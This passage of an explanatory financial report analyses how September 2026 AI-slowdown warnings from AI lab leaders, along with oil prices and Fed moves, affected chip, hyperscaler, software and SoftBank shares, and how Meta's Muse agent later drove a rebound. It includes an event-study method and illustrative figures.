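| Hyperscalers | S&P 500 communication services sector, which includes Alphabet and Meta | +2.8% | |
| Software | Adobe | +5.3% | |
| | Intuit | +5.5% | |
| | Autodesk | +7.8% | |

### Chips, memory and machines

Nvidia lost $176.6 billion of market value on Monday, which left it worth $5.08 trillion. According to 第一财经, its shares fell 8.3% over the five trading days that ended on Monday, so they had already fallen about 5% in the four days before investors could react to Amodei's essay. Less than three weeks earlier, on 27 August, they had jumped 8.7% after Nvidia forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year.

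Moadel (2026) reported in *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff* that memory stocks were falling most before New York opened. Memory prices swing a lot because one maker's chips can often replace another's, so a small surplus can push prices down quickly. By the close, though, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, had fallen further than Micron or Sandisk.

Companies that make chipmaking machines are probably even more exposed to a slowdown than chipmakers are. A chipmaker might, for example, buy 30 machines a year, 10 to replace old ones and 20 to expand. If demand for its chips stopped growing, it would need only the 10 replacements, so its orders would fall by two-thirds while its own sales stayed level.

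Micron opened 6.7% lower and AMD 5.2% lower, according to 钛媒体's *美股开盘*, a Chinese market bulletin, but both recovered part of that loss by the close. Nvidia opened 3.3% lower and closed 3.4% lower, and Broadcom and ASML also closed further down than they had opened. The largest chip companies therefore contributed little to the Nasdaq 100's rebound later that day.

Intel opened 7% lower. By 11:26 a.m., Intel and Marvell, which designs networking and custom AI chips, were each down between 5% and 6%, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The SOX chip index was down almost 6% at that point.

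Shares in suppliers that don't make chips fell too. Corning, Lumentum and Coherent, which make the glass fibre and lasers that connect computers inside data centres, fell 8% to 9% in early trading, as 21世纪经济报道's *美股半导体、存储芯片、光通信重挫，美光跌超7%，英伟达跌超3%* (2026) reported. Adam Crisafulli of the advisory firm Vital Knowledge called the morning's hardest-hit companies "pick and shovel" stocks, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). The name comes from the gold rushes, when shopkeepers who sold tools could make money whether or not their customers found gold, as long as they kept digging. Suppliers to the AI industry similarly need AI companies to keep building, so a call for those companies to slow down matters a lot to them.

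Coinbase, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, was up more than 7% that morning, and bitcoin rose too, so investors were not selling everything risky.

On Tuesday evening, Lam Research and CoreWeave were still more than 9% below Friday's close, so they had missed most of Tuesday's partial recovery in chip shares. CoreWeave's debt probably contributed to its steep share price fall, since the company would still owe interest even if AI labs rented fewer of its chips.

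### Seoul, Tokyo and Europe

South Korea's Kospi index fell 3.3% on Monday, four times as much as the Nasdaq 100. Samsung and SK Hynix did not fall much more than Micron, but Choe called them the Kospi's two most influential stocks, and the index has no group of hyperscalers to offset their losses.

Lee reported that foreign investors sold a net 3.29 trillion won ($2.4 billion) of Korean shares. Korean institutions sold another 1.17 trillion won, while small investors bought 2.97 trillion won. 성 (2026) reported in a Korean-language article, *코스피 '6700선' 붕괴⋯AI 속도조절론·美 금리 '겹악재'*, that foreigners had sold for four trading days in a row. The first three of those days came before the essay. Lee Kyung-min, an analyst at Daishin Securities, told 성 that Amodei's remarks had quickly made investors less keen on chip shares, but attributed the weakness in other industries to the expected rise in US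 interest rates and tension in the Middle East. Hyundai Motor, for example, lost 2.9%. Korean shares fell again on Tuesday, according to Yonhap's *Stocks extend losing streak to 4th session on external uncertainties* (2026).

In Tokyo, the memory maker Kioxia was down 9.3% in early trading and Advantest, which makes chip-testing machines, was down 4.9%, according to 中财网's *软银集团股价暴跌11% 此前有人呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026). Japan's main index, the Nikkei 225, was down only 0.8% later in the session. Chan's *Asian shares are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026) reported that Hong Kong and Shanghai were up 0.3% and 0.2% at the same time. Those rises are too small to show whether investors expected Chinese AI companies to gain if American ones slowed down.

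Some of the worst losses were in Europe. 第一财经 reported that Soitec, a French maker of specialised silicon wafers, lost 12.6%. Aixtron, a German company whose machines coat wafers with thin layers of material, lost 11.2%, and the chipmaker Infineon lost 7.7%. Emmanuel Cau, who heads European equity strategy at Barclays, said people were asking whether companies would cut their capital spending, or let it grow more slowly, to make AI safer. Slower growth alone could hurt these shares, because investors had already priced in years of fast spending growth.

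### Why a slowdown could help the companies that build data centres

Shares in Nvidia's largest customers rose instead. At 11:26 a.m. on Monday, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, according to Roytburg. Alphabet and Meta probably rose further in the afternoon, because the communication services sector, which they dominate, closed 2.8% higher.

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. As long as AI keeps improving exponentially, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and earn money from what they already own. Luria expected all of them to stop building and "just digest what they have."

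The argument is that AI labs would need less extra computing power for training if they took longer over each model. Hyperscalers could then cancel or delay some planned data centres, and suppliers would lose those orders. But customers would keep paying to use the hyperscalers' finished data centres, so with less spending on new ones, the hyperscalers would have more cash left over.

Luria compared this with Amazon, which built many warehouses during the pandemic and then cut back. Its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it had.

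The invented example below follows one hyperscaler for three years. Its spending on data centres is also its suppliers' revenue.

| $ billion (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2, race continues | Year 2, slowdown | Year 3, race continues | Year 3, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers, after running costs | 100 | 115 | 115 | 135 | 120 |
| Spending on data centres | 90 | 110 | 50 | 130 | 50 |
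| Free cash flow | 10 | 5 | 65 | 5 | 70 |

The slowdown starts in year 2. It does not reduce what customers pay that year, because the company already paid in year 1 for the data centres that open in year 2. By year 3 the company earns $15 billion less from customers than it would have in the race, but it spends $80 billion less. Over the two years it has $135 billion of free cash flow instead of $10 billion. Its suppliers receive $100 billion instead of $240 billion, or 58% less.

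If the table covered a longer period, the hyperscaler's advantage would shrink, because a company that builds less eventually has less to rent out. The hyperscaler's shareholders gain from a slowdown only if the cancelled data centres would have earned a poor return. Many investors had suspected since July that they would, which helps explain why they seemed pleased that Meta and Alphabet might spend less.

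Hyperscalers could not cut their spending as quickly as in the example, because they have signed multi-year leases and must keep replacing chips that wear out or become obsolete. They also rent computing power to the AI labs, so they would lose some income if the labs trained fewer models.

That last point may explain why some big spenders fell. Amazon, a major supplier of computing power to Anthropic, was down about 1.6% at 11:26 a.m. Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, fell as much as 6.1% early in the day before recovering to a loss of about 4%. But both companies had other problems. Amazon is also a retailer, and expensive petrol leaves shoppers with less to spend. Chinese media reported a new round of job cuts at Oracle the same day.

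### Why software shares rose

Autodesk sells design software, Intuit sells tax and accounting software, and Adobe sells tools for editing images and documents. Investors had earlier sold shares in companies like these because they feared AI-powered competitors, as Choe noted. If AI models improve more slowly, those competitors will take longer to become good enough to compete, and the software companies can expect more years of profit from their current products and more time to build AI into them.

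The size of the gains fits this reasoning. Suppose investors expect a software company to earn $10 a share each year for five years, until an AI rival wipes out its profits. Ignoring interest, each share is worth $50. Amodei's "extra year or two" would raise that to $60 or $70. Real investors considered both the loss of profits and the delay far less certain than this, so they didn't need much faith in Amodei's plan to push shares up 5% to 8%.

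But the same shares had also risen a month earlier, without any such news. *Software Stocks Soar in Rotational Trade* (Bleeker, 2026) reported that on 18 August investors moved money from AI hardware companies into software shares that had fallen sharply, a shift traders call a rotation. Intuit gained about 5% that day, nearly as much as on 14 September. Fund managers who sell chipmakers but want to stay in technology need other technology shares to buy, and cheap software companies are an obvious choice. So some of the buyers on 14 September may have had no opinion about how fast AI would improve.

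### SoftBank's second reason to fall

Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, fell as much as 13% in Tokyo on Monday, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (2026), and closed 10.7% lower. EconoTimes reported in November, in *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026), that SoftBank owned about 13% of OpenAI, an investment of $64.6 billion. OpenAI was still unlisted, so SoftBank shares were one of the few ways to bet on or against it.

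Altman's support for a slowdown was bad for SoftBank because OpenAI may grow more slowly if it releases new models more slowly. His confirmation that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 also hurt SoftBank. A listing would let SoftBank sell some of its OpenAI shares for cash, or borrow against them more easily because lenders could see what they are worth. Choe described the listing as "a potential gusher of cash" for OpenAI's early investors.

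SoftBank has to pay interest while it waits for that cash. Stanciuc reported on Tuesday that SoftBank had just borrowed $11.87 billion for its OpenAI investment, more than the $10 billion it had sought. At an assumed interest rate of 7%, this loan alone would cost about $830 million a year. The size of the loan suggests that lenders were less nervous about OpenAI than shareholders were, although the lenders may have agreed to it before the weekend.

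It is hard to tell which of the two reasons mattered more. The delay was largely known by September, so its confirmation should have hurt SoftBank less than the first reports did in June. SoftBank had also risen 22% in the week before, according to the German article *SoftBank-Aktie -14%* (2026). Even after Monday's loss it was about 9% higher than before that rally, so some sellers were probably taking profits.

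SpaceX lost only 2% after Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. AI provides just part of its business.

### How much Nvidia pulled the index down

Before trading began on Monday, Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion, and all the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were worth roughly $40 trillion. On market value alone, Nvidia's weight would be:

$5.26 trillion ÷ $40 trillion ≈ 13%

Nasdaq trims the largest weights in the index, which reduced Nvidia's contribution to Monday's 0.82% loss. If Nvidia's weight was 9%, for example, its 3.36% fall took 0.30 percentage points off the index, a little over a third of the loss. Without the trimming, it would have taken off about 0.44 points, more than half of the loss. Choe called Nvidia the biggest drag on the US market that day.

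Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta offset much of this. By 11:26 a.m. they had risen by an average of about 1.7%. If they made up 20% of the index between them, that added 0.34 percentage points, which would have cancelled out Nvidia's loss if Nvidia's weight was 9%, but not if it was 13%.

A similar estimate works for the whole index. The large chip, memory and machine companies in the table fell by roughly 4% on average, giving most weight to Nvidia. If such companies made up 30% of the Nasdaq 100, they took 1.2 points off it. The index lost only 0.82%, so the other members must have added almost 0.4 points, an average rise of about 0.5%. Even if chip companies made up only 25%, the rest still rose slightly. These weights are assumptions, but any reasonable choice shows steep losses among AI suppliers and small gains across most of the rest.

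### Would spending really fall?

Luria was describing what would happen if AI progress slowed, and he doubted that it would. He told Roytburg that the labs had not announced a halt to training and that either all of them would slow down or none would. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. If he is right, investors who sold Nvidia on Monday were reacting to something that may well never happen. Selling could still be reasonable. If a real slowdown would halve Nvidia's value and the weekend's news made one 5 percentage points more likely, the shares should fall by about 2.5%.

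The technology analyst Dan Ives wrote on X that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other model developers could use the time to catch up. He added that China was not slowing down, and Roytburg noted that Z.AI, one of the country's top labs, had raised another $5 billion that weekend. On this view, demand for computing power would not fall much, because new buyers would replace the old ones.

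Luria and Ives would both expect Meta to benefit from a slowdown, Luria because it could spend less and Ives because it could catch up. They differ over Nvidia, which would lose orders if Luria is right and keep most of them if Ives is. Monday's prices fit Luria's account better. Ives's argument is also weaker if the slowdown covers the whole industry, as Amodei wanted, since Meta would then have to slow down too. Chinese labs would probably buy many of their chips from Chinese makers, which would do little for Nvidia.

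Vivek Arya of Bank of America saw no slowdown in chip orders. He told clients on Tuesday that long-term supply agreements, commitments to reserve capacity and chip prices were also holding up, Xinhua reported. He said hardware and electricity were still in short supply. When customers are queuing for chips, a modest drop in demand shortens the queue before it reduces sales. Arya forecast a $3.2 trillion chip market in 2030, which implied growth of 18% a year.

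Arya had good evidence about the chip business before the essay but little about the essay's effect. He was writing three days after Amodei published it, too soon for any hyperscaler to have revised its plans for 2027. Any fall in orders would first show up in the hyperscalers' next spending forecasts, which they usually publish with their quarterly results in late October.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also responded on Monday. According to Yicai (第一财经), he praised Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic, for having the courage to voice his concerns, but said the panic rested on a false choice between fast innovation and safety. A week earlier he had predicted that cybersecurity would be AI's next big use, because companies would need AI to defend themselves against attackers who used it. Huang has an interest in selling more chips, but he may be partly right, since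 the outside testing Amodei proposed would also use computing power, though probably much less than training a new model.

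## How much of the fall did the warnings cause?

The warnings probably caused most of Monday's drop in chip shares, but only between a third and just over half of the Nasdaq 100's 1.5% loss over the two days. Oil prices and bond yields also rose on both days, and on Tuesday those rises were enough to explain the index's fall. The effects can't be separated precisely because investors learned of the essay and of serious trouble in the oil market over the same weekend.

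### Oil, bond yields and the Federal Reserve

On Friday 11 September an attack knocked out Saudi Arabia's east-west pipeline, which carries Gulf oil to the Red Sea, bypassing the Strait of Hormuz. AsiaOne's *Oil settles higher after Saudi strikes stoke supply worries* (2026) reported that this threatened up to 4% of the world's oil supply. The Gulf states then postponed their talks with Iran, which had been one of Friday's few hopeful signs.

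The price of oil was already rising when Asian investors began selling AI shares. *Crude oil tops $107 as major Saudi pipeline shuts* (Geo News, 2026) appeared at 9:21 p.m. on Sunday in New York, less than an hour and a half after trading opened in Seoul. A few hours later, *Oil nears $108 after Saudi Arabia shuts pipeline amid attacks* (Khan, 2026) reported a further rise. By 10 a.m. on Monday the price was around $110, according to *Brent Crude surges to $110 as Saudi pipeline shutdown deepens supply concerns* (IANS, 2026). It fell back after President Trump said Iran wanted a deal.

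| New York time | Brent crude | 10-year Treasury yield | Nasdaq 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, close | $104.61 | 4.96% | 29,368 |
| Monday, 10 a.m. | about $110 | briefly above 5% that morning | 29,004 |
| Monday, close | $105.68 | 4.98% | 29,127 |
| Tuesday, close | $108.75 | 5.04% | 28,938 |

Brent had already come close to $110 in the early hours of Friday, according to The Korea Times' *US stocks jump as oil eases, inflation comes in near expectations* (2026).

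The 10-year yield passed 5% on Monday for the first time in nearly three years, Choe reported, but it ended the day only 0.02 percentage points above Friday's level. That rise lowers the present value of a profit ten years away by about 0.2%, and Tuesday's rise of 0.06 points lowers it by about 0.6%. Most of the damage from higher yields had come earlier, since the yield was 3.97% before the war with Iran began in February.

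Friday's inflation report is a weaker explanation. The annual rate was only 0.1 percentage points above economists' expectations, according to CBS News' *Inflation stayed hot in August with annual pace of 3.4%*, and shares rose that day.

The expected increase in the Federal Reserve's interest rate was also already in share prices before the weekend. On Friday traders put the chance of a quarter-point rise the following Wednesday at 87%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks rebound as retreating oil prices offer Wall Street respite* (2026). On Monday they put it at 88%, Xinhua reported, a change too small to affect share prices much. Investors could still worry about what the Fed would signal for later meetings.

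Oil, inflation and interest rates overlap as causes, so adding up a separate effect for each would count some of the fall twice. Petrol, for example, accounted for more than a third of August's monthly price rise, according to *US inflation stayed hot in August, boosting odds of a rate hike* (Angelo, 2026).

### How an event study works

Economists have used event studies since the late 1960s to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. They work out how the share would probably have moved without the news, then subtract that from what it actually did. The difference is the abnormal return:

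abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. Alpha is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move, and it is usually tiny. To estimate them, a researcher takes perhaps 250 trading days before the news, plots the share's daily returns against the market's and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is beta, and its height where the market return is zero is alpha.

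Nvidia's shares fell from $218.29 to $210.96 on Monday 14 September (Kearing, 2026, *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Down 3.4%*), a return of −3.36%. The S&P 500, used here as a proxy for the market, returned −0.483%. The calculation below uses an alpha of 0.05% and a beta of 1.8, which are illustrative figures, not estimates from Nvidia's trading history.

Expected return = 0.05% + 1.8 × (−0.483%) = −0.82%

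Abnormal return = −3.36% − (−0.82%) = −2.54%

On these assumptions, the market's fall explains about a quarter of Nvidia's loss, and something particular to Nvidia or its industry explains the rest.

Nvidia's abnormal return of −2.54% on Monday is, by itself, weak evidence that the essay had any effect, because the share price is volatile. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal returns were 2%, a move at least this large in either direction would happen on about one day in five. Nvidia had also lost about 5% in the four trading days before the essay could affect it. The larger losses at ASML, Micron and Broadcom strengthen the evidence, but less than three independent falls would, because chip shares tend to move together.

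An event study also depends on the news being a surprise. Jacob Coxon's public departure from Anthropic and the delay to OpenAI's Astra model both came in the week before the essay. If they had already made some investors nervous about a slowdown, part of the effect came before Monday and the calculation leaves it out.

### When Nvidia is part of its own benchmark

Nvidia is so large that its own fall helped lower the S&P 500. The formula then counts part of that fall as a market-wide fall, which makes the abnormal return look too small.

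It is easy to take Nvidia out of the index. If its weight is w, then:

return of the rest = (index return − w × Nvidia's return) ÷ (1 − w)

Assuming Nvidia made up 8% of the S&P 500, the rest of the index fell only 0.23%, so Nvidia caused more than half of the index's loss. The table compares Nvidia's abnormal return under the two benchmarks, again using an alpha of 0.05%.

| Assumed beta | Benchmark: S&P 500 | Benchmark: S&P 500 without Nvidia |
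|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.7% | −3.1% |
| 1.8 | −2.5% | −3.0% |
| 2.2 | −2.3% | −2.9% |

Strictly, a researcher would estimate beta again for the second benchmark, but the direction of the error is clear.

Removing Nvidia from the index still leaves a poor benchmark, because the essay probably affected many of the other companies too. It hurt AMD and Broadcom and seems to have helped Alphabet and Intuit. A better benchmark would consist of companies with little to gain or lose from AI. Since more S&P 500 shares rose than fell on Monday, such a benchmark may well have been flat. In that case, nearly all of Nvidia's 3.4% loss was abnormal.

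The problem is worse for the Nasdaq 100 because AI companies make up so much of it. An event study that used the index as its market benchmark would subtract much of the effect it was meant to measure.

### When two pieces of news arrive together

The abnormal return includes the effect of everything that moved Nvidia's shares differently from the market that day. If AI shares are more sensitive than most to bond yields, it also includes some of the loss caused by higher yields.

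The essay and the news about the pipeline both came out while the stock markets were closed, so the first prices in Seoul on Monday already reflected both. This means researchers can't separate their effects by looking at the few minutes around each announcement, as they often do.

Between 10 a.m. and the close, Brent lost about four-fifths of its earlier rise, while the AI companies' statements still stood. If oil had been the main cause of the fall in chip shares, they should have recovered most of their losses. Instead, Nvidia regained nothing after its weak opening, Micron recovered only about a fifth of its loss, and AMD even less. This is better evidence than the event study that something other than oil caused the selling of chip shares.

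Tuesday points the same way. Oil and yields both rose about three times as much as they had on Monday, yet Nvidia gained 0.6%.

### A rough estimate for the whole index

Friday's price moves allow a guess at how much oil affected the Nasdaq 100. Brent fell by $3.02 that day and the index rose by about 265 points. If cheaper oil caused the whole gain, each $1 fall in Brent added about 88 points to the index.

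| Period | Change in Brent | Change in Nasdaq 100 if only oil mattered | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, up to 10 a.m. | about +$5.40 | −470 points | −364 points |
| Monday, 10 a.m. to close | about −$4.30 | +380 points | +123 points |
| Monday, whole day | +$1.07 | −94 points | −241 points |
| Tuesday | +$3.07 | −270 points | −189 points |

At 10 a.m. on Monday, the rise in oil prices alone could have accounted for the index's entire fall. But when oil came back down, the index should have recovered most of its loss, and it recovered only about a third. Over the whole day, oil prices don't explain 147 points of the fall, or 0.5% of the index, which is about a third of the two-day loss of 430 points.

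This method is crude because it relies on a single day. Oil was probably not the only reason shares rose on Friday, as relief that the inflation report was no worse may have contributed. If so, the method overstates the effect of oil, and the warnings caused more than 147 points of the fall. At the other extreme, if the warnings caused all of Monday's loss and none of Tuesday's, they account for 56% of the total.

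Both figures measure the net effect on the index, including the gains at software companies and some hyperscalers. The warnings moved individual shares much more.

### What fell on Monday

A rise in oil prices or interest rates hurts most industries to some degree, while a slowdown in AI mainly hurts companies that supply the AI industry. The pattern of gains and losses across industries is therefore useful evidence of how much the warnings contributed to the fall.

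Technology was Monday's weakest sector. If it made up a third of the S&P 500, its loss took 0.56 percentage points off the index, more than the index's whole loss of 0.48%. Health shares, which have little to do with AI or oil, gained 1.35%.

Eight sectors fell even though more shares rose than fell, because the largest companies dominate a sector's return. Monday's losses were concentrated in a fairly small number of large companies, whereas a general scare about interest rates usually lowers share prices more broadly.

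The 1.44% fall in industrial stocks, the second-worst of any sector, is harder to interpret. The sector includes data centre suppliers such as Caterpillar, but also airlines, which suffer when fuel becomes more expensive, so the warnings and higher fuel prices could each explain the fall.

The early selling in Asia is weaker evidence that the warnings caused the fall than it first appears. South Korea's Kospi had already fallen 1.8% and Japan's Nikkei 225 had fallen 1.9% on Friday, before Amodei published anything, and both countries are exposed to oil prices because they import nearly all their oil. The differences between stocks within each market do suggest an AI scare. On Monday the memory maker Kioxia fell far more than the Nikkei, and in Seoul SK Hynix lost more than twice as much as Hyundai Motor.

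### What fell on Tuesday

WGAU's *AI stocks hold steadier as Wall Street drifts lower* (2026) reported that AI shares were "a bit steadier" just after the opening on Tuesday. Consumer discretionary and utility shares ended the day with the largest losses.

Expensive oil and high interest rates tend to hurt both sectors. Petrol in the United States cost nearly $4.32 a gallon, up from $4.08 a month before, so households had less to spend on other things. Investors often buy shares in utilities for their steady dividends, which look less attractive when government bonds pay 5%. Xinhua reported that utilities fell 1.2%, while energy companies, which profit from expensive oil, rose 2.26%.

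A slowdown in AI could also hurt utilities, because data centres use a lot of electricity. But it would be strange for investors who feared one to sell utilities and buy chipmakers.

Darrell Cronk, president of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute, said investors were "less willing to pay premium valuations" for growth, which would usually hurt Nvidia more than most companies. With the same illustrative alpha and beta as before, Nvidia's abnormal return on Tuesday was about +1.4%, and its two-day total was about −1.2%. It therefore recovered more than half of its abnormal loss within a day. Investors may have decided they had overreacted, or Vivek Arya's optimistic note on chip orders may have reassured them. Lam Research and CoreWeave did much worse over the two days, so the warnings may still have been lowering some suppliers' share prices.

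### Did the warnings sink the market?

Xinhua headlined its report on Monday's trading *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, and many other outlets also linked the fall to the warnings. This is a fair explanation for chip shares, which fell sharply and stayed down after oil prices eased. The call for a slowdown was the obvious new reason to sell them.

Blaming the warnings for the fall is misleading for the market as a whole. The S&P 500 lost less than half a per cent, and most of its members rose. The warnings probably caused at least 0.5 percentage points of the Nasdaq 100's 0.82% loss. Roytburg, who wrote about the AI sell-off, still cautioned on Monday morning that "everything investors dislike is happening at once."

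It would be wrong to blame the warnings for Tuesday's losses, and the reporters who covered that day's close mostly didn't. Dittman (2026), in *Dow Loses 328 Points While Waiting for the Fed*, pointed to oil prices, bond yields and the coming Fed decision.

The warnings plausibly reduced the value of the Nasdaq 100 companies by $200 billion to $335 billion. Attributing the full two-day loss of $600 billion to them overstates their effect by a factor of two or three.

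## What drove the rebound, and which stocks led it?

The Nasdaq 100 had regained its whole two-day loss by the close on Thursday 17 September, two trading days before the jump in Meta's shares that later reports credited with ending the scare. Cheaper oil and demand for chip shares drove the first part of the rebound. Excitement about Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, then helped push the index to a record.

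| Close in September 2026 | Nasdaq 100 | Change | Nasdaq Composite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 15 | 28,938 | −0.65% | 25,981.57 | −0.78% |
| Wednesday 16 | about 28,944 (estimate) | about 0% | 25,978.43 | −0.01% |
| Thursday 17 | 29,442.12 | +1.72% | 26,414.72 | +1.68% |
| Friday 18 | 29,644.17 | +0.67% | about 26,515 (estimate) | +0.4% |
| Monday 21 | about 30,482 (estimate) | +2.8% | 27,122.09 | +2.3% |
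| Tuesday 22 | 30,732.40 | +0.82% | 27,244.28 | +0.45% |
| Friday 25 | about 30,500 (estimate) | −0.7% since Tuesday | about 27,045 (estimate) | −0.7% since Tuesday |

The estimates are based on the daily and weekly percentage changes in news reports. The Nasdaq 100 estimate for 25 September also assumes that the index slipped as much as the Nasdaq Composite after Tuesday.

### The Federal Reserve raises its rate

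On Wednesday 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75% and 4%. It was the first increase in more than three years. Investors had widely expected it, but the unanimous vote was notable, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen verlieren nach Zinsentscheid* (2026).

Share prices were steady until the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, began to speak (Dittman, 2026, *Dow Falls 631 Points After Fed Hikes Rates*). Warsh said that rates before the increase had not been restrictive, or high enough to hold the economy back, and investors took this as a sign of more increases to come. At one point the S&P 500 was down 1% and the Dow 1.7% (Roytburg, 2026, *Stocks slide toward lowest level since July after Warsh's hawkish press conference*). Both recovered a little by the close, leaving the Dow down 631 points, or 1.21%, and the S&P 500 down 0.45%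 (Business Standard, 2026, *US stocks ease as Fed hikes rates, Doe drops more than 1%*).

The technology indexes barely moved. The Nasdaq Composite lost three points, and the Nasdaq 100 gained a few. Among chipmakers, Intel rose 4%, Marvell 3.6%, AMD 1.7% and Nvidia 0.8%. Higher interest rates usually hurt such shares more than most, so investors must have had some other reason to buy them.

trend.at reported that nerves about AI had already calmed by then, and cited a note from analysts at Citigroup. They pointed out that AI developers regard safety and alignment as work that needs a lot of computing power, so worries about safety could increase demand for chips. This is plausible up to a point. If a slowdown cut a lab's computing for training by $2 billion a year, the lab would have to spend an extra $2 billion on computing for safety before chipmakers came out even. Nobody had shown that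 safety work would grow that much, but the note gave investors a reason to doubt that a slowdown would automatically mean fewer chips.

### Chip shares recover before Meta's news

On Thursday the Nasdaq 100 rose 1.72% and closed above its level on Friday 11 September, the last close before Amodei's essay. The chip companies Arm, Intel and AMD were among the index's best performers that day, with gains of up to 8.6%, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen gehen mit Zuwächsen aus dem Donnerstagshandel* (2026). Nvidia gained 2.5%, which took it slightly above its price before the essay.

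Falling oil prices helped stocks recover. Oil had been getting cheaper since Wednesday because investors hoped that Saudi Arabia would soon reopen its damaged pipeline. Haris Khurshid of the hedge fund Karobaar Capital warned that it was too early to assume the danger had passed, since the oil market had hardly any spare capacity to cover another breakdown. On reflection, investors also came to like Warsh's firmness on inflation. The fund manager Bob Edwards called Wednesday's fall in stocks an overreaction that had created a chance to buy.

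That day, Generac also said it would supply $8 billion worth of generators to Amazon's data centres. Generac's shares jumped about 18%, and Amazon's rose 2.1%. The two companies had probably negotiated the deal before Amodei published his essay, but the news bore directly on the fear of a slowdown because it showed that one of the biggest builders of data centres was still going ahead with its plans five days after the essay.

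The Nasdaq 100 rose another 0.67% on Friday 18 September. trend.at's *US-Börsen mehrheitlich wenig bewegt* (2026) reported that Sandisk, Lam Research and the storage-drive maker Seagate rose by up to 11%. Lam Research had been one of the biggest losers earlier in the week. Nvidia rose only 1.3%, although Jensen Huang had just said he expected its chip sales to double over the next year.

Cheaper oil can't explain the whole recovery, because it should have helped other industries too. Between Tuesday's close and Friday's, the Nasdaq 100 rose 2.4% and the S&P 500 rose 0.9%, while the Dow fell 0.8%. Investors singled out chip shares for buying, as they had for selling on Monday. Oddly, the Nasdaq 100 ended the week of the AI scare 0.9% higher, while the Dow, which has far less to do with AI, had its worst week since March.

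### What Muse does

Muse is an AI agent that handles everyday chores for its user. Dong said investors expected agents to take over chores such as comparing prices, booking trips and dealing with customer service. Meta was testing a service that would have a human concierge support Muse.

Meta's Muse app went to number one in the download charts, wallstreetONLINE's *DAX verhalten, Ölpreise steigen wieder und Meta löst Tech-Rallye aus* (2026) reported. On 21 October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse was therefore already available when Amodei's essay came out, but investors' expectations of how popular it would become changed the following week.

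For much of the year, investors had doubted that Meta's AI spending would pay off. The company makes its money mainly from advertising, so its data centres have to make money largely through its own products. A hit with consumers was the first good sign in a while that the spending might pay off.

The news was good for chipmakers because agents could increase demand for computing power. An agent that books a trip has to search, compare options, fill in forms and check the result, and it runs the AI model again at nearly every step. If millions of people use agents every day, the companies behind them will need a lot of computing power just to run models they have already trained. A slowdown in building better models would barely reduce this demand.

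Muse's popularity did not guarantee a profit. If all 10 million people paid a hypothetical $10 a month, the app would bring in $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of the $130 billion or more that Meta planned to spend on long-lived assets in 2026. Investors were betting that Muse would grow enormously or help Meta sell more advertising.

### Monday 21 September

Meta's shares rose 11.4% on Monday, which put them on course for their best month in more than a decade. Intel rose 12.1%, AMD 10%, Marvell 5.4% and Nvidia 2.3%, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026). AMD's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Dong reported that Arm rose 17% in one day, probably also Monday, and that the SOX chip index rose 6% over Monday and Tuesday.

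Arm, Intel and AMD gained far more than Nvidia, as they had on Thursday. All three are known for central processors, the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software. Nvidia's main products do the heavy arithmetic inside AI models, but an AI agent also needs central processors to open web pages and run other programs. Investors who expected an agent boom may have seen more room for growth at Arm, Intel and AMD. The three companies also had news of their own, including reports that SK Hynix might work with Intel to make chips in the United States, which had helped Intel's shares since Wednesday.

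If Meta made up 4% of the Nasdaq 100, its jump added about 0.46 percentage points to the index, or a sixth of Monday's 2.8% gain. Most of the rest came from chipmakers and other technology companies. Oil prices fell again that day.

Investors changed their minds about data centres within a week. On 14 September Meta's shares seemed to gain from the idea that it might spend less, while its suppliers' shares fell. On 21 September both rose, because investors thought the spending might be worthwhile. Meta had not changed its long-term plans in between, so the two reactions are hard to reconcile as judgments about those plans. Rhys Williams, chief strategist at Wayve Capital Management, told Bloomberg that the swings in both directions were astonishing and that business fundamentals could hardly explain them.

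### Which index set the record?

The Nasdaq Composite set a closing record of 27,122.09 on Monday 21 September and another of 27,244.28 on Tuesday. The Nasdaq 100 reached a record of 30,770 late on Tuesday and closed at 30,732.40, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen uneinheitlich* (2026). That close was 2.4% higher than the one on 26 May, when the index first finished above 30,000. It had probably already passed its June record on Monday, since it closed that day at about 30,482.

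Few other shares joined in on Tuesday. The S&P 500 ended within a tenth of a point of Monday's close, and the Dow fell 0.36%, even though American and Iranian officials had just met for their first direct talks since June. High oil prices and fear of another rate rise held buyers back, according to ntv's *KI-Fantasien geben der Wall Street Auftrieb* (2026). Muse also limited the gains, because investors had begun to work out which companies it might harm.

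### Companies that profit from habit

Many businesses earn money from customers who keep paying out of habit when they could get a better deal elsewhere. Investors call this consumer inertia, and an AI agent that constantly looks for better deals could reduce it. Shares in big banks, insurers and online travel agencies fell on Tuesday for this reason, trend.at reported. JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo lost up to 4%, the insurer Allstate 5.5% and the brokerage Charles Schwab 6.1%.

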